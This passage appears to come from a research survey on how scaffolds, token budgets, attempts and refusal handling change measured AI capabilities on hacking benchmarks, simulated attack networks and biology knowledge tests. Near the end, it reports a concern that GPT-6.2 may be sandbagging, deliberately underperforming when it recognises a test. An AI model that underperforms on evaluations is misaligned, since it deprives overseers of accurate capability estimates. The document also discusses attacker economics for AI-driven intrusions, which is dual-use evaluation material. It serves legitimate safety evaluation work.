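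The number of flaws found is now much larger. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a newer agent that found a flaw in Chrome's sandbox, the barrier that contains malicious web pages. The flaw allowed an escape from the sandbox and had been in the code for more than 13 years. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined, and Big Sleep now checks code changes every day. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run of an OpenAI pipeline in November 2026 confirmed and wrote patches for 948 Linux flaws that let a user gain higher privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

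Finding a flaw doesn't mean that anyone will use it in an attack. In the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is 1.3 percent, about the same as for flaws in general. But the total is growing quickly. By 13 November 2026 the number of flaws disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than double the figure for all of 2025, as Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?*

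## How much do hacking-exercise scores depend on the agent's design?

Four groups ran InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks, with different agents in 2023 and 2024, so it has a longer record than Meta's tests. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (*InterCode*, 2023) took the tasks from picoCTF, a site where high-school students practise hacking. The model gets a short description, some files and a command line, and has to find a hidden string, called the flag.

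Early scores were low. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks with the original agent, and in March 2024 Google DeepMind reported 24 out of 81 for Gemini 1.0. That September, Abramovich and colleagues solved 72 out of 100 with EnIGMA, an agent with tools for programs that keep running and wait for input, such as debuggers. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from Palisade Research, reported 81 out of 85 with an agent that had no such interactive tools. Its comparison with earlier scores leaves out which model EnIGMA used and how many attempts DeepMind made.

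| Agent | Model | Tools and limits | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original InterCode agent | GPT-4 | Command line, 10 actions | 1 | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Google DeepMind's agent | Gemini 1.0 | Not given | Not given | 24 of 81 (30%) |
| EnIGMA | Not given | Command line, interactive tools | 1 | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Palisade's version of the original agent | GPT-4 | Command line, 10 actions | 1 | 40 of 85 (47%) |
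| Same | GPT-4 | Same | 10 | 53 of 85 (62%) |
| Same | GPT-4o | Same | 1 | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| Same | GPT-4o | Same | 10 | 43 of 85 (51%) |
| Palisade's own agent | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | Command line, added hacking programs, 30 actions | 5 | 81 of 85 (95%) |

The percentages exaggerate Palisade's lead. Palisade dropped 15 tasks that its agent could not have solved, most of which needed unavailable internet resources. With GPT-4, the original design scored 40 percent on the full set and 47 percent on the reduced one, though it solved 40 tasks each time. The 72 tasks EnIGMA solved would be 85 percent of the reduced set if they included none of the 15. EnIGMA also had only one attempt per task, while Palisade's agent had five. Palisade showed that a model could do very well without interactive tools, but the gap between 72 and 95 percent doesn't measure how much better its design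 was.

### Better agents and newer models

The comparison is fairer for GPT-4o, because Palisade ran it with both designs on the same 85 tasks. It solved 43 with the old design and ten attempts. With the new design and five attempts, it solved 79 when it did all the work itself, including the planning. The redesign added at least 36 tasks, or 42 percentage points. Some of this gain came from letting the agent take 30 actions per attempt instead of ten.

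Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gemma 2* that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 28 of 76 InterCode tasks and the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62, a gain of 45 percentage points. They refer to a single published method for these tests, so the agent was presumably much the same for both models. On this benchmark, a better agent and a newer model each added roughly 40 to 45 percentage points, though the two comparisons used different models and slightly different tasks.

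A poor agent design can also rank models in the wrong order. With the original agent and one attempt, GPT-4o solved 14 fewer tasks than the older GPT-4, although GPT-4o could solve nearly all the tasks with a better agent.

### What Palisade changed

The original agent showed the model only its last five actions and cut each result to 500 characters. Palisade kept the whole history and allowed 3,500 characters per result. It also installed missing programs that the model had tried to use. Earlier agents had often found the flag but run out of turns before submitting it, so Palisade allowed more turns.

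The new agent had to write its reasoning before each command, a technique called ReAct. It also used an OpenAI feature that forces answers into a fixed format, which prevented malformed commands and flags. Partway through each attempt, o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, wrote a plan for the remaining steps.

Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of their best agent at a time:

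| Change | Tasks solved out of 85 | Tasks lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 | 10 |
| No enforced answer format | 73 | 8 |
| 10 actions instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| No added programs | 78 | 3 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

Apart from using the weaker model, removing the answer format lowered the score most, and that format has little to do with hacking skill. METR would call many of those failures spurious. The differences of two or three tasks may be noise, because the same agent often solved a task in one attempt and failed it in the next.

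The table probably understates how much the whole design mattered. The five changes that keep the models' roles the same or drop the planner add up to 21 fewer solved tasks, while the full agent solved 38 more tasks than GPT-4o did with the old design and ten attempts. One part can make up for the loss of another. In this series, Palisade also never removed ReAct, which it considered the most important improvement, or tested the final agent with a single attempt.

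More elaborate designs didn't always help. Palisade tried one that proposed five commands at every step and followed the most promising two, but it did no better than ReAct with a plan. In the original InterCode experiments, Yang and colleagues found that ReAct raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate on database queries from 47.3 to 58.7 percent but lowered it on command-line tasks from 46.5 to 20.5 percent. The comparison gave the simpler method an advantage, because it kept going until the scoring program reported success, while the ReAct agent had to decide when it was done.

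Some of the flags may have been in the models' training data. When Palisade told its agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. The team thought those seven tasks were simply easy. The agent solved at least 72 of the other 76 tasks. GPT-4o had the same training data under both designs, so memorised flags are unlikely to explain most of its gain.

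### What $36 of computing can add

Palisade's engineers improved their agent by hand over several weeks. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how far an agent could improve without such help. The Princeton-led team allowed less than $36 of computing, which bought eight hours on an H100 AI chip. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model with public weights, and gave the agent no outside information except whether each attempt had succeeded.

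On 36 InterCode tasks, the agent started with an average success rate of 58 percent in one attempt. The best method improved this by more than 40 percent, which implies a score above 81 percent. The team compared five methods:

- repeating the attempt
- allowing more actions within an attempt
- letting the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure
- training the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at other tasks
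- letting the model redesign the agent's workflow

Rewriting the prompt worked best within the budget. But part of the gain comes from extra attempts, because the 58 percent score is for one attempt and the improved score allows several. Prompt rewriting still beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts, so even pass@k can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

An attacker can use this method only when they can try again after failing. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. The attacker then needs a higher success rate on the first try. Training and workflow redesign can raise that rate, and both produced some improvement, but they use up more of a small budget because the agent has to practise on other tasks first.

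### When extra design added little

Some later experiments found much smaller effects. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 180 runs of a hacking agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each run, the agent had the same professional tools and one of four amounts of written "skills", such as attack templates and lessons from earlier sessions. It succeeded in 35 of 45 runs without the skills and in 39 of 45 with all of them, which added about 35,000 tokens of text.

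That gain of 8.9 points was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval: −6.8 to +24.6 points), but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Chacko and colleagues suggest that written advice matters less when tools give clear and immediate feedback. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that an agent already succeeding 78 percent of the time has little room to improve.

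Extra advice may have hurt on one task, which required deducing a secret from how long a program took to respond. The agent succeeded in two of three trials with the templates alone, but in one of three with everything. The added lessons had steered it towards an unsuitable technique. Three trials are too few to rule out chance.

A larger test came from a group of government AI institutes. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the institutes ran two openly released models, which they call E and F, on 79 InterCode tasks and on Cybench, a harder set of 40. Each model had a command line, a Python tool, ten attempts and up to 2.5 million tokens. The institutes then varied the setup:

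- **Prompts:** Two prompts with extra reasoning instructions brought no improvement. Model E's average score on InterCode was 67.5 percent with the original prompt and about 62 to 63 percent with the others.
- **Tools:** Removing either the command-line tool or the Python tool had no significant effect overall. The models found ways around the loss, such as running Python from the command line, but used far more tokens.
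- **Token budget:** Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes.
- **Temperature:** Raising this setting, which makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average InterCode score by about 39 percent. Model F was less sensitive.

These results are compatible with Palisade's because the starting points differed. The institutes' initial setup already had the basics, whereas Palisade's cut off output and stopped after ten actions. Google's Naptime re-run started from an even barer setup. The institutes' tool removals were also mild, since Python remained on the machine after they removed the dedicated Python tool.

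The institutes' data suggest that considerable room for improvement remained elsewhere. Model E solved 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. All of these would count as solved under pass@10. Model F also gave up in about 40 percent of its failed runs with the original prompt. Wei and colleagues had removed the give-up command from their agent, but the institutes did not test that change.

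Faults in the test environment may also have lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. One prompt misnamed a file, which made four of ten attempts fail. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the environment did not cause every such failure.

### Do recent models need elaborate scaffolds?

Hacking exercises probably don't require an elaborate agent design. A model needs to run commands, see the results and have enough turns to finish, but newer models can do more of the planning themselves. The ReAct design made GPT-4o reason before it acted, which reasoning models already do. In *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents reproduce known flaws in real software, switching on GPT-5's reasoning mode alone raised its score from 7.7 to 22.0 percent. The same change raised Claude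 Sonnet 4's score only slightly.

Testers now often use simple scaffolds. For Cybench, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gave agents only a command line, Python and a way to submit answers. But these studies don't compare simple and elaborate scaffolds for a current frontier model on tasks it still fails, where a better scaffold could help most.

Specialist work can still make a difference. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that Armadin's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin used extra training and human expertise, so this isn't evidence for scaffolds alone. Training can also lower scores. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares two models that developers made by further training the same model. The original model solved 19.7 percent of NYU CTF Bench, another hacking benchmark,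 while one of the further-trained models solved 23.4 percent and the other 4.8 percent.

### Cybench and other tests in late 2026

*Cybench* (2024) drew its 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. They are much harder than InterCode's but no longer challenge the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100 percent in single attempts on 35 of the tasks, according to *Section 3*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's cyber tests. In *CT0* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 27 out of 33 with three attempts per task. OpenAI explained in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it had stopped reporting results on high-school-level exercises because they were too easy.

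CyberGym scores have also risen quickly. The best agents in the original paper solved about 20 percent of its tasks, but *Feyospace-v1* lists 85.6 percent for GPT-5.5 Cyber and 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview.

Weaker models can still find Cybench hard, so a low score is weak evidence about AI in general. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that four models each solved between 17 and 27 percent of it in ten attempts, and took this as a sign of the limits of frontier models. Anthropic's models scored much higher, so these results did not reflect a limit of frontier models as a group.

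A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Palisade's agent had at most four tasks left to gain on its version of InterCode. If a model already scores 100 percent, another scaffold might make it much better at attacking a real network, but its score on the test can't rise.

Testers can make scores fall again by tightening the conditions. *CT0* divides Cybench into 171 guided subtasks and allows one attempt at each with a small budget. Its strongest comparison model scored 56.1 percent. Tighter conditions help to distinguish between models, but the model might be able to complete some of the remaining 44 percent with more attempts or a larger budget.

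Harder tasks better show what a model can't yet do. In Google's 2024 tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 82 percent of its InterCode tasks, but four of 13 in Google's own set and none of 13 in a challenge based on the training site Hack The Box. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, the exercises that agents still struggled with in live competitions included new kinds of mathematical cryptography and flaws that depend on the exact timing of events. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding environments with active defenders.

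## How far do cyber scores still rise with larger budgets?

In the government institutes' joint exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no extra successes. But in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results showing that much larger limits did help. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow.

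AISI and Irregular each ran some of their own private hacking tasks on models released in November 2025 and on earlier models. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of acting and reading the result. Both groups of models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. The earlier models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so they mostly used the extra budget on attempts that still failed. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

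Each doubling of AISI's token budget added about the same number of percentage points, which may explain the result of the joint exercise. If a doubling adds three points, going from 2.5 to 5 million tokens adds only those three, which are easy to miss on 79 tasks, while going from 2.5 to 50 million adds about 13. The exercise also used openly released models, which may have been worse at using long runs.

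Under the same pattern, each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. Runs are still fairly cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average at the 50-million limit, and none cost more than $60. Irregular's runs cost less than $1 for easy challenges and up to $20 for most others, though a few hard ones came close to $100. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's suite would cost about $3,550 per model.

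McFadyen and colleagues examined results for ten models on those 71 tasks and found that all ten models' scores were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens.

Some of the gain from larger budgets comes from extra time rather than greater skill. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break cryptographic algorithms. When Mythos 5 had 16 hours per task instead of two, it solved 47 of 49 tasks in one group, up from 42, and 164 tasks with scaled-down algorithms, up from 119. The paper attributes the improvement to having time to build and run attacks, not to new ability in cryptanalysis, though the difference matters little to people who rely on an algorithm that is broken.

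### How a run continues after the context fills up

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A 200,000-token window fills up long before a run has used 50 million tokens. The budget counts input as well as output, so a model with 100,000 tokens of history uses at least that many on every turn, and 50 million tokens allow at most 500 such turns.

AISI's solution was compaction, and Irregular used something similar. When the history gets too long, the model writes a summary of the earlier turns, the scaffold replaces those turns with the summary, and the run continues. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens in their experiments, about 65 percent of the smallest context window among their models.

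Without compaction (replacing earlier history with a summary) or some other way to manage the history, the run may end when the context window is full, and raising the token limit then has no effect. The score curve would flatten for a reason unrelated to the model's hacking ability. But compaction can also omit details the model needs later, such as a password it has to use 200 turns later.

### Two simulated networks

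Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models on two cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines. It has to complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines, to take data from a protected database. The other range involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

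With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no plateau. This seems to be a relative gain, which would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to about 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported. An attacker can get this improvement without extra skill by paying for more tokens.

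The best single run completed 22 steps, which Folkerts and colleagues estimated would take an expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. AISI now estimates that an expert would need 20 hours for the whole range. On the industrial range, the newest models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

If Opus 4.6 kept gaining about 5.8 steps with each tenfold increase in its token budget, it would need nearly 70 billion tokens to average all 32 steps. A 100-million-token run with this model cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so the full attack would cost roughly $57,000 at the same rate. No one has tested whether the trend holds that far.

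In April 2026, a newer model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, became the first to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). A later version of the same model completed it in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). By August, the best result on "The Last Ones" was seven of ten, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

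| Model on "The Last Ones" | Token limit | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| GLM-5.2 (public weights) | 100 million | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (public weights) | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
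| Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | Not given | 6 of 10 |

The better model still needed a large budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed the range with less than 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped the budget at 10 million, it would have recorded no complete attacks for Mythos Preview, and a reader might have concluded that the model could not carry one out.

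The finding of no plateau does not hold for every model. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they examined on the range were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably at the limit of its ability, and the later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score, though below the maximum. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a model could stall like this because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Some of these averages also rest on very few runs. For three of the older models, AISI had 15 runs at up to 10 million tokens but only five at up to 100 million.

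### The effect on time horizons

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80 percent success rate. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to four hours.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, which measured horizons at a 50 percent success rate, found a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

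The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would, for example, shorten a horizon's doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9. Two testers using different budgets could give governments different accounts of how fast the same models are improving.

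AISI kept the lower limit in its regular tracking because a fixed limit makes results comparable over time, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

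Those results are hard to reconcile with a two-hour frontier horizon at 2.5 million tokens. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths, and six long tasks constrain its upper end only weakly. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is longer than any task in the suite. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The increase with budget is clearer than the exact value of either horizon.

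### How many tokens does a longer task need?

AISI compared how long tasks take humans with how many tokens models use to complete them, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens among all the models it had observed. Even in these runs, tasks that take humans longer needed more tokens, which suggests that longer tasks have a higher minimum token requirement and that the increase is not just due to inefficient models.

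The fitted relation between tokens and human time is a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. In AISI's examples, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. These examples fit only if human time grows as tokens raised to that power. If tokens instead grew as human time raised to that power, going from a minute to an hour would multiply token use by at most 60, which is too little to get from thousands to millions.

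With h for human hours, T for tokens, T₁ for the tokens needed on a one-hour task and b for the exponent, the relation is

h = (T / T₁)ᵇ

If a one-hour task takes exactly 1 million tokens, a budget of 50 million reaches tasks of 50⁰·⁷, or about 15 hours, at the lower exponent. Other budgets work out as follows:

| Token budget | Human hours if b = 0.7 | Human hours if b = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
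| 2.5 million | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 million | 5 | 10 |
| 30 million | 11 | 30 |
| 50 million | 15 | 50 |
| 100 million | 25 | 100 |

The 20-hour range that needed at least 30 million tokens falls between the two columns. With the lower exponent, the table also comes close to AISI's horizons of two and 14 hours. That match is partly luck, since the starting point of 1 million tokens is an assumption and the relation describes the success that used the fewest tokens, not 80 percent reliability. The starting point is probably too low for long projects, because a 40-hour week of work would take about 194 million tokens at the lower exponent, far fewer than the billions AISI gives. Individual tasks also vary a lot around the trend.

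Still, the relation shows that a fixed token limit cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first, while allowing full attempts at short ones.

### Cost per success

Testers have to stop at some budget, even if scores are still rising. METR (2026) notes that testers commonly report the score at which the curve levels off, which has no clear meaning if the curve never does. One alternative is to set a target score and report the budget needed to reach it.

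Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a related measure, expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one cryptographic challenge, a leading model succeeded in only 1.7 percent of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. On a harder-looking challenge, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16 percent of runs. Each run cost $40.18, so a success cost $965, and many criminals could afford a success on either challenge.

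The second challenge also shows that a budget can be too large. Its successful runs cost $7.15 on average, so most of the money was spent on failed runs that continued to the 1,000-turn limit. If every successful run cost $10 or less, stopping all runs at $10 would cut the cost per success to at most about $240.

AISI and Irregular therefore calculate this cost at several budgets and look for the lowest point. On difficult tasks, it was high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeded, then fell, and then rose again as runs continued after a fatal mistake. An invented example has the same shape:

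| Spending limit per run | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 0.5% | $1.00 | $200 |
| $5 | 10% | $4.80 | $48 |
| $20 | 25% | $17 | $68 |
| $50 | 30% | $39 | $130 |

An attacker with unlimited attempts does best to stop each run at $5 and start again. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar pattern in longer runs of four agent systems on tasks outside cyber. The agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but starting separate sessions eventually became a better use of the budget than extending one.

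AISI suggests that finding the low point can help testers get the most from their spending. The low point is a good guide to what an economical attacker would do, but it doesn't show the model's highest success rate. In the example, a tester who stopped at $5 would report a success rate of 10 percent for a model that can reach at least 30 percent. Any task that the model solves only late in a run would also look impossible. An attacker with one chance at a particular target would gladly pay $50 for the higher rate.

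The range run that cost $85 with Opus 4.6 cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an attacker can't simply replace skill with cheap tokens. For tasks that no run has solved, Irregular wants testers to state how much they spent before giving up, since a failure after $10,000 is stronger evidence of a model's limits than one after $2.

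### Detection and the need to recognise success

The two ranges in the budget study had no live defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so longer runs carried no extra risk of being stopped. Suppose instead that each turn had a 0.5 percent chance of alerting a defender. A 50-turn attack would then go unnoticed about 78 percent of the time, and a 500-turn attack about 8 percent. A larger budget could therefore raise test scores while adding much less to the chance of breaking into a guarded network.

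AISI's ranges also deliberately include an attack route, which real networks may not have. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the two models have since broken into a better-secured range that had no deliberate route.

Long runs, like repeated attempts, help most when success is easy to recognise. In AISI's hacking tasks, the model learned whether it had succeeded and could keep trying if it had not. A real attacker may have to guess whether stolen data is genuine, or whether an exploit that works on a copy of the target will work on the target itself.

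The budget study covered only cyber, and AISI cautions that the same scaling may not hold even for all software engineering. More tokens help most when the model can test and correct its work, as McFadyen and colleagues also found when they compared seven benchmarks.

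## How much capability do biological and chemical tests miss?

A model answering written biology questions has nothing to run and no error messages to learn from, so a larger budget helps it less than in a hacking task. Models already outscore human experts on most of these questions. Both facts suggest that better elicitation would raise scores only a little, and the few direct comparisons mostly support this. The argument is weaker for tests in which a model uses biological software, and too few chemistry tests have been published to tell whether it holds there.

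### Scores and expert baselines

Much of the public detail comes from OpenAI and from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk and tests models before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes four written tests that inform the company's High rating:

- **Tacit knowledge:** 60 multiple-choice questions on things that people usually learn only by doing the work or by knowing someone who has.
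- **The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT):** 350 questions from SecureBio, each describing a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image. The model sees four to ten statements and must select every true one and no false ones.
- **ProtocolQA, open-ended version:** 108 published procedures into which the question writers inserted a serious error. The model reads what went wrong and explains the fix in its own words.
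- **TroubleshootingBench:** 156 similar questions with subtler errors, based on 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not online.

The table also includes two of the UK AI Security Institute's question sets. The institute reports its scores relative to experts, so the table's scores for those two sets are conversions.

| Test | Recent score | Expert baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
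| Tacit knowledge | 84.1% (GPT-5.6 Terra, counting refusals as correct) | 80% (the experts' most common answers) |
| VCT | About 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | About 22% (average expert) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 43.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 54% (80th-percentile expert) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) |
| UK biology questions | About 61% (best model by October 2025) | 38% |
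| UK biology troubleshooting | About 83% (best model by October 2025) | 44% |

OpenAI sets its expert baselines differently for different tests. On the tacit-knowledge test, it uses the experts' most common answer to each question, which usually gives a higher score than most of the experts get individually. On the VCT, the average expert scored about 22 percent, but OpenAI set its warning score at 31 percent, roughly the 80th-percentile expert's score.

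The VCT's all-or-nothing marking also makes the gap between models and experts look larger. Suppose every question had six statements and test-takers judged each one independently. An expert who judged about 78 percent of statements correctly would get only 22 percent of the questions right. A model would need to judge about 92 percent of statements correctly to score 61 percent. The model would still be clearly better, but the gap would be 14 points per statement, compared with 39 points per question.

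### What better elicitation added

Refusals have the largest effect. GPT-5.4 scored 65 percent on the tacit-knowledge questions if OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as wrong, and 83.8 percent if it counted them as right. The second figure is an upper bound, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. If it had done as well on them as on the questions it answered, it would have scored about 80 percent. OpenAI's warning score is 80 percent, so whether the model reaches it depends on how the testers treat refusals.

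SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports VCT results for four versions of the model with different safeguards, all of which scored between about 59 and 62 percent on the questions they answered. The safeguards had little effect on the model's accuracy on those questions, although they did affect which questions it would answer.

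Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for running a model as a coding agent, did not visibly raise GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model scored 68 percent both with and without Codex on World-Class Biology, an open-response test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. On the VCT, it scored about 54 percent without Codex, which matches SecureBio's best result for the model in any setup.

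The effect of web search is less clear, because OpenAI does not give separate scores for these tests with and without it. Search should help most on questions about published facts, and less on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures for that reason.

There is some support for the claim that knowledge tests leave little room for higher scores, although models have not reached the maximum. GPT-6.2 Astra misses 39 percent of the questions on the VCT, and no one knows how many of those it would answer correctly with a better setup. The comparisons above cover refusals and one scaffold, but not very large budgets or task-specific training. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss further on biology, but few developers publish such experiments.

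The missing points on the VCT hardly matter for OpenAI's High level, because GPT-6.2 Astra already scores about twice the warning score and further elicitation could only raise its result. Further elicitation could change the conclusion only on a test where a model scored below the warning score. Of the four tests, this applies only to ProtocolQA, where GPT-5.6 Sol fell short by 10.5 points, or about 11 questions.

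That shortfall is odd, because the same model beat strong experts on TroubleshootingBench, which has subtler errors and procedures that the model cannot have read. The grading may explain it. A procedure can fail for several reasons, and a grader looking for the planted error may reject another sensible fix, which METR would call a spurious failure. An expert could find out whether this happened by checking the rejected answers by hand, which would take much less time than designing a new test.

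Scores have also stopped rising. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI suggests that the test may be saturated and the difference due to noise. But a score of 48 percent is far below the maximum. The questions that models still get wrong may have faulty answer keys, or models may have stopped improving at this kind of work.

GPT-6.2 also did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High-level biology tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, partly because it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The lower scores are weak evidence for this, since noise could also explain them. On SecureBio's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and modestly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on molecular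 biology and World-Class Biology.

### A high score and the real task

Even a test with no headroom can miss capability if it measures the wrong thing. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares naming the capital of Laos from memory with the much easier task of choosing it from a list of four cities. The VCT partly avoids this problem because random guessing succeeds only about 6 percent of the time on a question with four statements, and about 0.1 percent of the time on one with ten.

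Batalis's other example bears directly on ProtocolQA. Finding an error added to a published procedure is different from helping a person whose experiment has just failed. In the test, the model is told that there is an error and given an accurate description of the result, whereas a person in a laboratory may have misread the result, left out the detail that matters or made several small mistakes. A model could therefore do well on the test and poorly in the laboratory. It could also do better in the laboratory, because it could ask questions, look at a photograph and suggest a quick check before committing to an answer.

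OpenAI built BioBasicsBench to test agents on something closer to everyday lab work. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent interprets raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results.

Long-form planning tests ask for a complete procedure instead of a single answer. The UK AI Security Institute first saw models write feasible procedures in late 2024. When it asked people without a science background to write them, those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible procedure as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean about 54 percent of the model group succeeded.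 This is one of the few results that separate a model's help from what a web search provides, though it covers only writing the procedure, not the laboratory work.

### Biology with tools

OpenAI used three tests of design and prediction for its Critical level in biology. Scores on these tests are much further from the maximum, which leaves more room for hidden capability.

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | Warning score |
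| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capsid packaging | Predicts how well variants of a viral shell used in gene therapy will assemble | 0.529 (rank correlation) | 0.600 |
| Protein binding | Picks out the working protein from five similar candidates | 7.6%, within four attempts | 30% |
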